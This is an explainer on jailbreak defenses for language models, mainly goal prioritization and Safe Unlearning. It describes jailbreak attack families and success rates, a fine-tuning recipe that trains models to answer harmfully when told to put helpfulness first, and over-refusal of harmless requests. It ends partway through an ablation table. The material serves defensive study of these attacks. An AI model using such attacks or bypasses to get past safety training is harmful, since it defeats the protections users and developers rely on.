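# Goal prioritization and safe unlearning as jailbreak defenses for language models

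## What is a jailbreak, and what were these two defenses meant to fix?

Goal prioritization and Safe Unlearning are methods for protecting against jailbreaks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is an input written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. The Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published the first method in November 2023 and the second in July 2024. Goal prioritization uses a prompt or extra training to make a model rank safety above helpfulness. Safe Unlearning trains a model until harmful answers become very improbable, and also teaches it to refuse. The two methods start from different explanations of why jailbreaks work.

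### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This teaches it facts, languages and file formats, as well as harmful material. After pretraining, the model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model example questions with the answers it should produce. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make those answers more probable. For a harmful question, the example answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare different answers to the same question, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Some developers have another AI model make some of the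 comparisons.

All of this teaches by example, so the model tends to refuse inputs that resemble the ones it learned to refuse. This works well as long as people ask plainly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested this tendency in GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models in spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests from the safety testing of their makers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single attack raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, although the attacker could see only the chat. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model.

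Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and most later work on the subject, including the Tsinghua papers, draws on them. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request so that refusing it would go against the first two aims. One such attack worked on a quarter of the requests to GPT-4. When they reversed the instructions that came with the request, it worked on none, so the attack depended on what those instructions said and not just on the extra text. They traced the conflict to the training objective. The version of RLHF used for InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, rewards preferred answers, but it also penalizes the model for drifting from the model it started as and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore competes with these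 terms even during safety training.

Their other reason, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model has many abilities that safety training never covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a common text encoding, while GPT-4 could read them and answered 34% of the harmful ones. The more capable model therefore had a weakness that the older one lacked, which is part of why the authors doubted that larger models and more data would solve the problem. Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every attack that relied on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such cases, and it even refused a harmless question framed the same way, but other kinds of attack still worked.

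This evidence was indirect because the companies kept the weights and training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and the exact reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the account, starting from mismatched generalization to examine whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

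### Two diagnoses from Tsinghua

Four months after *Jailbroken*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a narrower cause for the conflict between goals in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. They argued that SFT and RLHF do not explicitly teach a model whether helpfulness or safety has priority. The model still refuses a plainly worded question, such as their example of how to sneak into a movie theater without paying, because its training included refusals of similar questions. But a disguised request resembles nothing in the safety training, and the model has no general ranking to fall back on.

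This is a more hopeful diagnosis than the one in *Jailbroken*, which suggested that developers might have to build human values in from pretraining onward. If only a ranking is missing, a developer can add it later with a prompt or extra fine-tuning. The diagnosis also implies that a bare reminder to be safe will fall short, because it stresses safety without ranking it above helpfulness. But a ranking helps only once the model recognizes that a request puts the two goals in conflict, and a good disguise may hide that conflict. Goal prioritization therefore has the model write "internal thoughts", a short analysis of the request, before it replies.

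Zhexin Zhang, then a doctoral student, and Junxiao Yang, then an undergraduate, share first authorship of the paper, and Minlie Huang is its corresponding author. The bibliography dblp lists these three and Pei Ke on the November 2023 preprint. The version published in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, added Hongning Wang of Tsinghua and Fei Mi of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab.

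In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, the same group (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) observed that attackers can word a harmful request in very different ways, but the answers they want look much alike because they draw on the same knowledge. SFT mainly teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, so a request worded in a new way may get past it. Training against the harmful answers would not require anyone to anticipate those wordings. "Harmful knowledge" here means whatever a harmful answer needs, including a specific racist joke as well as instructions for a weapon.

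Safe unlearning is meant to avoid both problems described in *Jailbroken*. If the model could no longer produce the harmful answer, it would matter little whether a disguise was unfamiliar or the model put helpfulness ahead of safety. But the argument requires harmful answers to be alike, which is easier to accept for many disguises of one question than for different questions. The unlearning paper's authors say it seems unlikely at first glance that training on answers about theft would affect answers about bombs, and this effect became their main subject.

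*From Theft to Bomb-Making* first appeared on July 3, 2024, under the title *Safe Unlearning: A Surprisingly Effective and Generalizable Solution to Defend Against Jailbreak Attacks*. Zhang and colleagues revised it that November and again on May 20, 2025. The 2025 version has the present title and concentrates on the "ripple effect", meaning unlearning that spreads to harmful topics absent from the training examples. It compares several methods that make harmful answers improbable, and describes Safe Unlearning as a light extension of earlier work, not a primary contribution. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists the paper for 2025, but the entry doesn't mention a track or workshop, so it doesn't establish that the paper was part of the main conference.

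### The families of attack

The two papers test their defenses on overlapping sets of attacks. A prompt attack surrounds the harmful question with other text, such as a role for the model to play, and requires only a chat window. A perturbation attack changes the question itself, for instance by encoding it. A gradient attack requires the model's weights and uses them to search for added text, often unreadable, that makes a harmful answer more likely. In an iterative attack, a program, sometimes another language model, repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target model's responses. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes both the question and the first words of the model's answer. A combination attack uses methods from more than one of these types.

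Which of these attacks a developer has to worry about depends largely on how much access users have to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run all of them. A model behind a chat window is less exposed, but gradient attacks can still work on it because attack text found using one model sometimes works on another.

### Counting successes

The usual score for a defense is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts whose answers a judge marks as unsafe. Suppose a tester disguises each of 20 harmful questions in 5 ways, making 100 attempts, and the judge marks 12 answers as unsafe. The ASR is 12%. But if those 12 answers belong to 9 different questions, an attacker who tries all 5 disguises gets unsafe answers to 9 of the 20 questions, or 45%.

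Repeated tries have the same effect. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 400. A low ASR measured with one try per prompt is therefore little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying.

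The judge is a further source of error. Wei and colleagues labeled more than 5,000 answers by hand, but most researchers leave the job to a program. For goal prioritization, Zhang and colleagues used a small language model fine-tuned to spot unsafe answers, with an accuracy of about 96%. For the unlearning experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, whose makers reported about 94.5%. Those numbers sound reassuring, but accuracy lumps together two mistakes with opposite effects. If *s* is the true share of harmful answers, then

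$$\text{reported ASR} = s \times \text{(share of harmful answers caught)} + (1-s) \times \text{(share of safe answers flagged)}.$$

A judge's false alarms can far outnumber the hazardous answers it correctly flags. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If 10% of a model's answers were hazardous, a judge with those error rates would report about 42%. The benchmark's developers tuned the judge to miss few hazardous answers, accepting more false alarms. They use its output to grade systems against a fixed reference, and warn against reading the rates as precise estimates.

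When a defense reports a very low ASR, the concern is that the judge missed harmful answers, since false alarms can only raise the figure. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked several judges against human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. On this evidence, purpose-built classifiers are the better choice, and both Tsinghua papers used them for their main tests.

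Small differences in ASR should still be treated with caution. A judge with 96% accuracy makes around 40 mistakes in 1,000 answers, as many as the total number of successes at an ASR of 4%. A fall from 60% to 5% would be too large for these mistakes to explain, but a gap between 3% and 5% might well be noise. Judges can also make more mistakes on some attacks or defenses than on others. In one test in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the best reported score dropped to last place after a correction for false alarms. The ASR also depends on the definition of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful attacks as successes, and a stricter rule would give lower rates for the same answers.

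### New disguises, new questions, and the price of refusing

An in-distribution test uses cases like those in the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses cases of a kind that training did not include. The Tsinghua papers divide the two differently. In the main training runs for goal prioritization, the training data includes a few kinds of disguise, mostly role play and claims of special permission, and the out-of-distribution test uses other kinds. In the unlearning experiments, the training data includes no disguises. The in-distribution test uses 100 harmful questions from the training set, and the out-of-distribution test uses 100 others from the same list of 200 in HarmBench. "Generalization" therefore means handling new disguises in the goal prioritization paper and handling both new disguises and new questions in the unlearning paper, so a good result on one is weak evidence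 about the other.

The unlearning paper adds a measure that needs no judge. Perplexity expresses how improbable a model finds a given text. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to the next token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 10,000, the typical token has a probability of one in ten thousand. Zhang and colleagues had a model without safety training write harmful answers, then computed their perplexity under the models they were testing. The undefended ones scored around 2, which means they found such text quite natural. A high score shows that a particular wording has become improbable. The same content in other words could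 still be within reach.

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, and none of these measures would detect the problem. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, a 2023 question set that includes 250 harmless questions that look alarming, and report the share of those that the model refuses.

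## How does goal prioritization work?

If jailbreaks succeed because models never learned which goal comes first, the simplest remedy is to state the order in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues designed one version of goal prioritization that does just this, for developers who can access a model only through an API. A second version, for developers who have the weights and suitable training data, teaches the model this order through fine-tuning. In both versions, the model writes a short analysis of the request before it replies.

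### The prompt version

The prompt is about 500 words long and surrounds the user's input. It opens with an instruction to "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". To apply this ranking, the model should refuse if an answer could be unsafe or harmful, and otherwise help as thoroughly as it can. Without the instruction to help, a model could follow the ranking by refusing every request.

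The prompt then gives two worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. This doesn't change the model's weights, but language models tend to continue the pattern of the preceding text. The harmless example is a question about how to get good grades, with a response in two labeled parts. The first, "internal thoughts," is a statement that the question is safe and that answering it would not violate the priority requirement. The second, "final response," is a ten-point list of study tips that takes up about half of the prompt.

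The harmful example asks for instructions for making a bomb. Zhang and colleagues lightly disguised the request by putting a respectable question before it and using an insistent tone, so the model sees the ranking applied to a user who is trying to get around it. The internal thoughts in this example are that the instructions could be harmful and that safety has priority, and the final response is a one-sentence refusal. The prompt ends with a reminder to write the thoughts first, followed by the user's actual request.

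The order of the two parts matters because each token the model writes depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that a request is harmful, a refusal is the natural continuation. Zhang and colleagues describe the analysis as a buffer that makes complicated requests less likely to deceive the model. The user doesn't need to see the analysis. PandaGuard, an independent toolkit that includes a copy of the defense, searches the model's output for the label of the final response and passes on only the text after it (*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.goal_priority*).

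Suppose a user asks for the easiest way to sneak into a movie theater without paying, and hides the question in a jailbreak that usually works. With the goal prioritization prompt, the model should first write a line or two noting that the user wants help to avoid paying, that this could be illegal and that safety comes first. It should then refuse, and the user sees only the refusal. But the prompt doesn't define "unsafe" or "harmful", so the model has to judge from its earlier training whether sneaking into a movie counts. If the jailbreak makes the question look innocent, the model's thoughts will resemble those in the example about grades, and it will answer in full.

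The analysis can also lead to a refusal for a poor reason. In one of the paper's examples of a successful defense, the user asked how thieves break into cars, supposedly to protect one, and the surrounding text contained crude language. In its internal thoughts, ChatGPT objected to the language and the disrespectful tone but didn't mention theft. The same question might have received an answer if the prompt had been polite.

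Zhang and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023, had trouble with the default prompt, so they wrote a variant. It puts the harmful example first, moves the format instructions to after the user's request, and warns the model twice against being too cautious.

### How Self-Reminder differs

The main comparison in their experiments was with Self-Reminder, another prompt-only defense. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a short passage before the user's request and another after it. The first tells ChatGPT to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content, and answer the request "in a responsible way". The second repeats the reminder.

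Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep their behavior in line with their intentions. They also noticed that many jailbreaks work by putting ChatGPT into a special "mode". They reasoned that if a model's behavior depends on its mode, an outer mode of responsible behavior should make it harder for a user's text to create another inside it.

Xie and colleagues tested this on 580 attempts, combining 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful instructions. The ASR for ChatGPT fell from 67% to 19%. For Vicuna, an open model whose training put little emphasis on safety, it fell only from 87% to 70%. They suggest that a reminder works only on a model that already has the relevant values.

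Zhang and colleagues argue that Self-Reminder falls short because it doesn't rank the model's goals. In one of their examples, a role-play attack asked ChatGPT for two answers to a question about breaking someone out of jail. With Self-Reminder, ChatGPT refused in one answer and explained the importance of respecting the law, but started giving the requested help in the other. With goal prioritization, it refused outright.

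Besides the ranking, goal prioritization includes worked examples and a written analysis, which Self-Reminder lacks. A better score for goal prioritization could come from any of the three.

### Training on both rankings

Fine-tuning is supposed to make the long prompt unnecessary. Once a model has learned what the ranking means, a short instruction should be enough to apply it. Zhang and colleagues expected the model to ignore the instruction if every training question came with "safety first" and a safe answer. An instruction that never varies carries no information about which answer is correct, so the model could do equally well in training by learning only which questions to refuse, as in ordinary safety training.

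So they also trained on the opposite ranking. Every harmful question appears twice, once with each ranking, and the two copies have opposite answers. Each harmless question appears once, with a randomly chosen ranking, and always has a helpful answer.

| Questions | Ranking in the input | Internal thoughts | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless | Either one, at random | Written by ChatGPT | Helpful answer from GPT-4 |
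| 500 harmful | Safety first | Written by ChatGPT | Refusal from ChatGPT |
| The same 500 | Helpfulness first | One fixed text | Harmful answer from Vicuna-13B |

The harmless questions came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions and answers. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and in the main training runs each appeared inside one of 55 known jailbreak prompts. Together, these make about 11,000 examples, 500 of which end in a harmful answer.

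The internal thoughts in this data don't show how anyone reached the answers. For the harmless questions, ChatGPT received each question with its finished answer and wrote thoughts to fit both. For the harmful answers, Zhang and colleagues found that safety-trained models avoided writing thoughts that put helpfulness first, so the researchers used the same text in all 500 cases, stating that the question is unsafe but that helpfulness has priority.

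The training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for fine-tuning. For each example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. Let *x* be a question and *y* a target text, including both the thoughts and the final response. Let $g_S$ be the instruction to put safety first, $g_H$ the instruction to put helpfulness first, and *g* a random choice between them. The loss then has three terms:

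$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{harmless}} \log P(y_{\text{helpful}} \mid g, x)\; -\sum_{\text{harmful}} \log P(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid g_S, x)\; -\sum_{\text{harmful}} \log P(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid g_H, x)$$

Reducing the loss makes the model more likely to answer harmless questions helpfully, whether safety or helpfulness comes first. For harmful questions, it makes the model more likely to refuse when safety comes first and to give a harmful answer when helpfulness comes first.

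With harmful answers in the training data, the model can no longer minimize the loss while ignoring the instruction's ranking of goals. Suppose it gives the refusal to some harmful question a probability of *p* regardless of the ranking. The harmful answer can then have a probability of at most $1-p$, so the question adds at least $-\log p - \log(1-p)$ to the loss. This bound is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A model that uses the ranking can bring both terms close to zero. Without the harmful answers, the model could bring the refusal term close to zero while ignoring the ranking.

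The harmless questions get helpful answers under both rankings, so the model may learn that the ranking matters only when the two goals conflict.

If the movie theater question were one of the 500, it would appear twice in training, in the same disguise. The target would be a note that the request is harmful and then a refusal when safety came first, or the fixed text and then advice on getting in without a ticket when helpfulness came first. After training, the developer adds only a brief instruction to each request. In PandaGuard's copy, it comes after the user's question and reads "you should prioritize safety over helpfulness. Avoid helpful but unsafe responses." The model then writes its own thoughts about the theater question and, if the training worked, refuses.

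Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Training the larger one took about 16 hours on four A100 chips, which is little computing time by the field's standards.

### Who gets to state the ranking?

This recipe deliberately trains a model to give harmful answers when told that helpfulness comes first. Zhang and colleagues started from versions of Llama 2 without safety training, which would have answered many harmful questions anyway, but the recipe also trains the model to give such answers in response to a plain one-sentence instruction.

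The ranking is ordinary text in the model's input, so the defense depends on who can write that text. Anyone who downloads the weights can supply the opposite ranking, so they don't need a jailbreak. In a hosted chat product, the developer adds the safety-first instruction to every request, but a user can still type a contrary one. The input then contains two conflicting rankings, a case the training recipe doesn't cover. PandaGuard's code sends the developer's ranking and the user's question together as a single user message, so the model gets no signal that the ranking has more authority than the question.

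Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that urged ChatGPT to put users' questions first, and the defense mostly still worked. But they used the prompt version of the defense, on a model they had not trained to obey the opposite ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how the fine-tuned version would respond to the same attacks.

The harmful answers may not have been worth including. When Zhang and colleagues left them out, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by only one to three percentage points. For a model whose weights will be public, that benefit seems too small to justify a built-in way to turn the defense off.

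### Goal-Conditioned DPO

In *Goal-Conditioned DPO*, Maeng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also trained models toward two opposite goals. They credit the idea to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to pursue whichever goal it is given, and they compared their method with the Tsinghua one. They set the goal in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, by describing the model as either a good bot or a bad bot.

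Their training method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question. Instead of imitating one target text, the model learns to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. Let *u* be the user's question, *g* the goal in the system prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid g,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid g,u)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid g,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid g,u)}\right]\right)$$

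where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Under the good-bot goal, the preferred answer to a harmful question is a refusal. Under the bad-bot goal, the two answers trade places.

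Maeng and colleagues used a smaller dataset than the Tsinghua set, with 400 harmful questions and 200 harmless ones. They got both answers to each harmful question from the model being trained, first asking it directly to get the refusal, then using a jailbreak to get the harmful answer. The data doesn't include internal thoughts.

Goal-Conditioned DPO reduced the average ASR on Vicuna-7B from 67.1% to 5.0% over plain questions and five kinds of attack. The fine-tuned version of goal prioritization, as Maeng and colleagues reproduced it, averaged 17.5%. Nearly all of its failures came from one attack that succeeded 99.2% of the time, while no other attack exceeded 4.2%. Goal-Conditioned DPO was most vulnerable to a different attack, which succeeded 21.7% of the time against it but never against goal prioritization. With so few attacks in the test, adding or dropping one could change which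 method looks better.

A comparison with ordinary DPO gives better evidence that training on both goals is useful. On Llama2-7B-Chat, ordinary DPO produced an average ASR of 1.3%, slightly lower than the 1.7% of the goal-conditioned version. But the model trained with ordinary DPO also began refusing most harmless instructions, a shortcut that conditioning on the goal prevented. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, dropped from 5.62 to 1.23, while the goal-conditioned model scored 6.08.

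The system prompt is a better place for the ranking than the user's message, but only while the developer controls it. Maeng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the system prompt could undermine the defense. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can change that prompt.

### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models are vulnerable because they often treat a developer's instructions and a stranger's text as equally important. They modelled their solution on operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others. Their hierarchy ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above the results of web searches and other tools.

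They made two kinds of training data to teach this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first kind covers lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones, which the model should follow. They split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions, spread those over the levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. The second kind covers lower-ranking instructions that conflict with higher ones. They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

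A hierarchy of instruction sources resolves different cases from a hierarchy of goals. If a theater chain's chatbot has a system message restricting it to showtimes and ticket sales, a question about sneaking in conflicts with that message, and the model should not comply. If the system message describes only a general assistant, there may be no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't contradict any earlier instruction. They excluded jailbreaks from the training data to test whether the training would generalize, and report that robustness to them still rose by more than 30%. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

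Later researchers have added more levels. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained models on a five-level hierarchy with a form of DPO. They compared this with three-level training and found a tradeoff between generality and specialization.

### Written policies and reasoning about them

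OpenAI now publishes a priority order for its models in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm (OpenAI, 2025), which is close to how Zhang and colleagues described jailbreaks two years earlier. Its rule is narrower than "safety first" because the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer.

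According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, cover such matters as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, including requests for help with a bomb. Most other policies are defaults. For example, a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself can generally have them, because his request outranks the default policy against abuse.

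OpenAI also explains why it wouldn't rely on a general instruction to be helpful and safe. People disagree about what those words require, so a model with no further guidance would have to draw the boundaries itself, and the public would have nothing specific to debate. The same objection applies to the Tsinghua prompt, which ranks safety above helpfulness without defining either. Written rules still require some interpretation, such as deciding whether advice on how to avoid paying for a movie ticket falls under a hard rule.

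The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, not how to train them, and OpenAI says its models do not yet follow it fully. OpenAI also keeps revising it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on August 18, 2026, that removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a log of the company's announcements, lists another on October 29 that clarified guidance on five core values, human intent and oversight.

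Later work also has close parallels to the other part of goal prioritization, reasoning before answering. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) attributes jailbreaks to shallow safety training, which leaves models refusing harmful requests without understanding why they are harmful. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, developers teach a model the text of safety policies and train it to reason about them before it answers. The model can therefore reason from specific rules, whereas the internal thoughts in the Tsinghua method relied only on a ranking of two goals.

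OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Zhang and colleagues included the opposite ranking in their training data to prevent one such failure.

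## How much did goal prioritization reduce jailbreaks, and does that confirm its explanation?

In the main test, the goal prioritization prompt reduced ChatGPT's attack success rate from 66.4% to 3.6%. Fine-tuning reduced Llama 2's rate to a similar level. Zhang and colleagues present these results as support for their view that jailbreaks succeed because models lack a ranking of goals. The reductions are too large to be measurement error, but they come from a narrow set of attacks. The evidence also suggests that the method works more because of the written analysis than because of the ranking.

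### What the test contained

Zhang and colleagues combined 50 attack prompts with 20 harmful questions, for 1,000 attempts per model. Of the 50, 39 are prompt attacks. Some use role play or claim special permission, some shift the model's attention by restricting the form of the answer or presenting the request as a harmless task, and a program made ten by varying human-written jailbreaks. The other 11 are four gradient attacks, four perturbation attacks and three combinations. The average counts every attempt equally, so it mostly reflects prompt attacks. The set has no iterative or prefilling attacks, and it uses the same gradient attack texts for every model, which are easier to defend against than attacks found by a new search on each model.

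The questions and the ten machine-written prompts come from *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study of automatic jailbreaking. Zhang and colleagues took the 20 questions with the highest jailbreak success rates in that study. This choice leaves plenty of room for a defense to show an effect, but it also makes the undefended models look worse than they would on typical questions.

The judge came from the same study. Yu and colleagues combined each of 100 questions with 77 human-written jailbreaks, labeled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies by hand, and used them to train the judge. Zhang and colleagues considered it suitable because their 20 questions are among those 100. But its accuracy of about 96% is for replies from an undefended ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues used it on other models and on answers shaped by a defense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a judge may do worse on models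 it wasn't validated on, and that a defended model can look robust because its style of answering leads the judge to miss harmful content.

In validation, the judge caught 94.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe ones, so false alarms alone could produce an ASR of nearly 3%. But judging errors could explain all of ChatGPT's improvement only if the judge missed about 19 of every 20 harmful answers once the defense was in place.

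Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token at each step, so each attempt produced one nearly fixed answer. Chat products usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a user who repeats a failed attack might succeed on a later try. ChatGPT's ASR of 3.6% means 36 attacks succeeded. Those successes could all come from two or three questions, or each of the 20 questions could account for at least one.

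### Results with the prompt

Zhang and colleagues revised the prompt between the November 2023 preprint and the ACL paper, using a different harmful example and a much longer harmless one. The undefended rates stayed the same, so the new wording probably explains why the defended rates changed.

| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder (preprint) | Goal prioritization (preprint) | Goal prioritization (ACL paper) |
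|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.4% | 19.2% |

The prompt worked very well on OpenAI's two models, although the much simpler Self-Reminder also prevented most jailbreaks on GPT-4. On Vicuna-7B, more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. In the preprint's breakdown, attacks that claim special permission worked on this model 79.2% of the time with the defense and 75.0% without it. A small model may be unable to follow a long set of instructions when the input contains competing ones.

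Twenty questions is a narrow test, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a wider one with 217 questions in nine categories, including malware, fraud and hate speech. They combined each question with 15 attack prompts, for 3,255 attempts per model. This time ChatGPT judged the answers, using nine worked examples, and counted any answer without an explicit refusal as unsafe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* identifies the choice of evaluator as an important source of variation in measured success, so rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

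With goal prioritization, ChatGPT's ASR fell from 46.0% to 2.2%, compared with 31.3% with Self-Reminder. The defense therefore wasn't limited to the 20 original questions. Vicuna-7B again improved much less, from 57.8% to 42.9%, only slightly better than the 45.2% with Self-Reminder.

In another test, GPT-4's attack success rate fell from 3.0% to 1.4%, whereas its undefended rate in the main test was 48.3%. The undefended rate depends on the attacks, questions and judge, so a result such as "from 48% to 3%" describes one test and not a general level of risk.

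### Results with training

For the fine-tuned version, Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 2 models without safety training and compared three ways of tuning them. Ordinary tuning used only harmless questions with helpful answers. Refusal tuning added harmful questions inside jailbreak prompts, always answered with the same one-sentence refusal. Goal prioritization added the goal rankings, the internal thoughts, and harmful answers for the cases that ranked helpfulness first.

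The 13-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 71.0% after ordinary tuning, 20.3% after refusal tuning and 6.6% after goal prioritization. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 69.6%, 18.7% and 4.6%. Most of the improvement came from refusal tuning, which shows the model some jailbreaks paired with refusals and is what any developer would try first. Goal prioritization cut the remaining rate by about two-thirds for the larger model and three-quarters for the smaller one.

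Goal prioritization also needed less training data than refusal tuning. It had a lower ASR with 1% as many harmful questions as harmless ones than refusal tuning had with 5%. Raising the percentage from 3% to 5% made little difference to goal prioritization in most settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few jailbreak prompts (55) for more harmful questions to help.

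On the wider test, the larger model's ASR was 67.8% after ordinary tuning, 13.1% after refusal tuning and 3.6% after goal prioritization. Goal prioritization did worse than refusal tuning in only one category, sexual content, where its ASR was 21.0% against 18.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that some questions in this category, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, have safe answers that the judge still counted as unsafe under its rule.

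### Attacks unlike the training data

Zhang and colleagues classed test attacks as out-of-distribution if they were neither role play nor claims of special permission. On these 29 attacks, the larger Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of about 27% after refusal tuning and 7% after goal prioritization. The gap of almost 20 percentage points is wider than the nearly 14 points on the full test, which is consistent with goal prioritization generalizing better.

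But not all 29 were really new to the model. The ten machine-written prompts are variations on human-written jailbreaks, and they seem very similar to the training examples. Refusal tuning reduced their ASR from 75.5% to 16.5%, about as much as it did for attacks that ask the model to play several roles, a type that training covered. The three combination attacks also provide little evidence, because they never worked on the model after ordinary tuning.

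Attention-shifting and gradient attacks are better tests. Refusal tuning lowered the ASR only from 65.6% to 48.8% for attention-shifting attacks and from 65.0% to 43.8% for gradient attacks. After goal prioritization, the rates were 13.1% and 6.3%. These are the best results in the paper because they show a large benefit where ordinary refusal training generalized poorly, but they come from only 12 attack prompts combined with the same 20 questions.

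Zhang and colleagues then removed every jailbreak from the training data and kept only the plain harmful instructions, so all 50 attacks were unlike anything in training. They had to take the helpfulness-first answers from a different model, Alpaca-7B, because Vicuna-13B refused most of these instructions without a jailbreak. The ASR for the larger Llama 2 model was 34.0% with goal prioritization and 56.8% with refusal tuning.

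The preprint's abstract describes this as a reduction by half. That is correct relative to the 71.0% for ordinary tuning, which doesn't teach the model to refuse anything. Compared with refusal tuning on the same plain questions, the reduction is about 40%. This is still a considerable improvement, but one attack in three succeeded. A developer would need to include some jailbreaks in the training data to get close to the headline results.

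### Ranking or reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the method and repeated the test. The table below gives the results for the larger Llama 2 model. The three columns on the right average the rates they reported for each kind of attack, weighted by the number of prompts. "Familiar" attacks are role play and claims of special permission.

| Training | All 50 attacks | 21 familiar | 10 machine-written | 19 others |
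|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 71.0% | 91.9% | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| Refusal tuning | 20.3% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 32.4% |
| Goal prioritization without thoughts | 14.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 29.8% |
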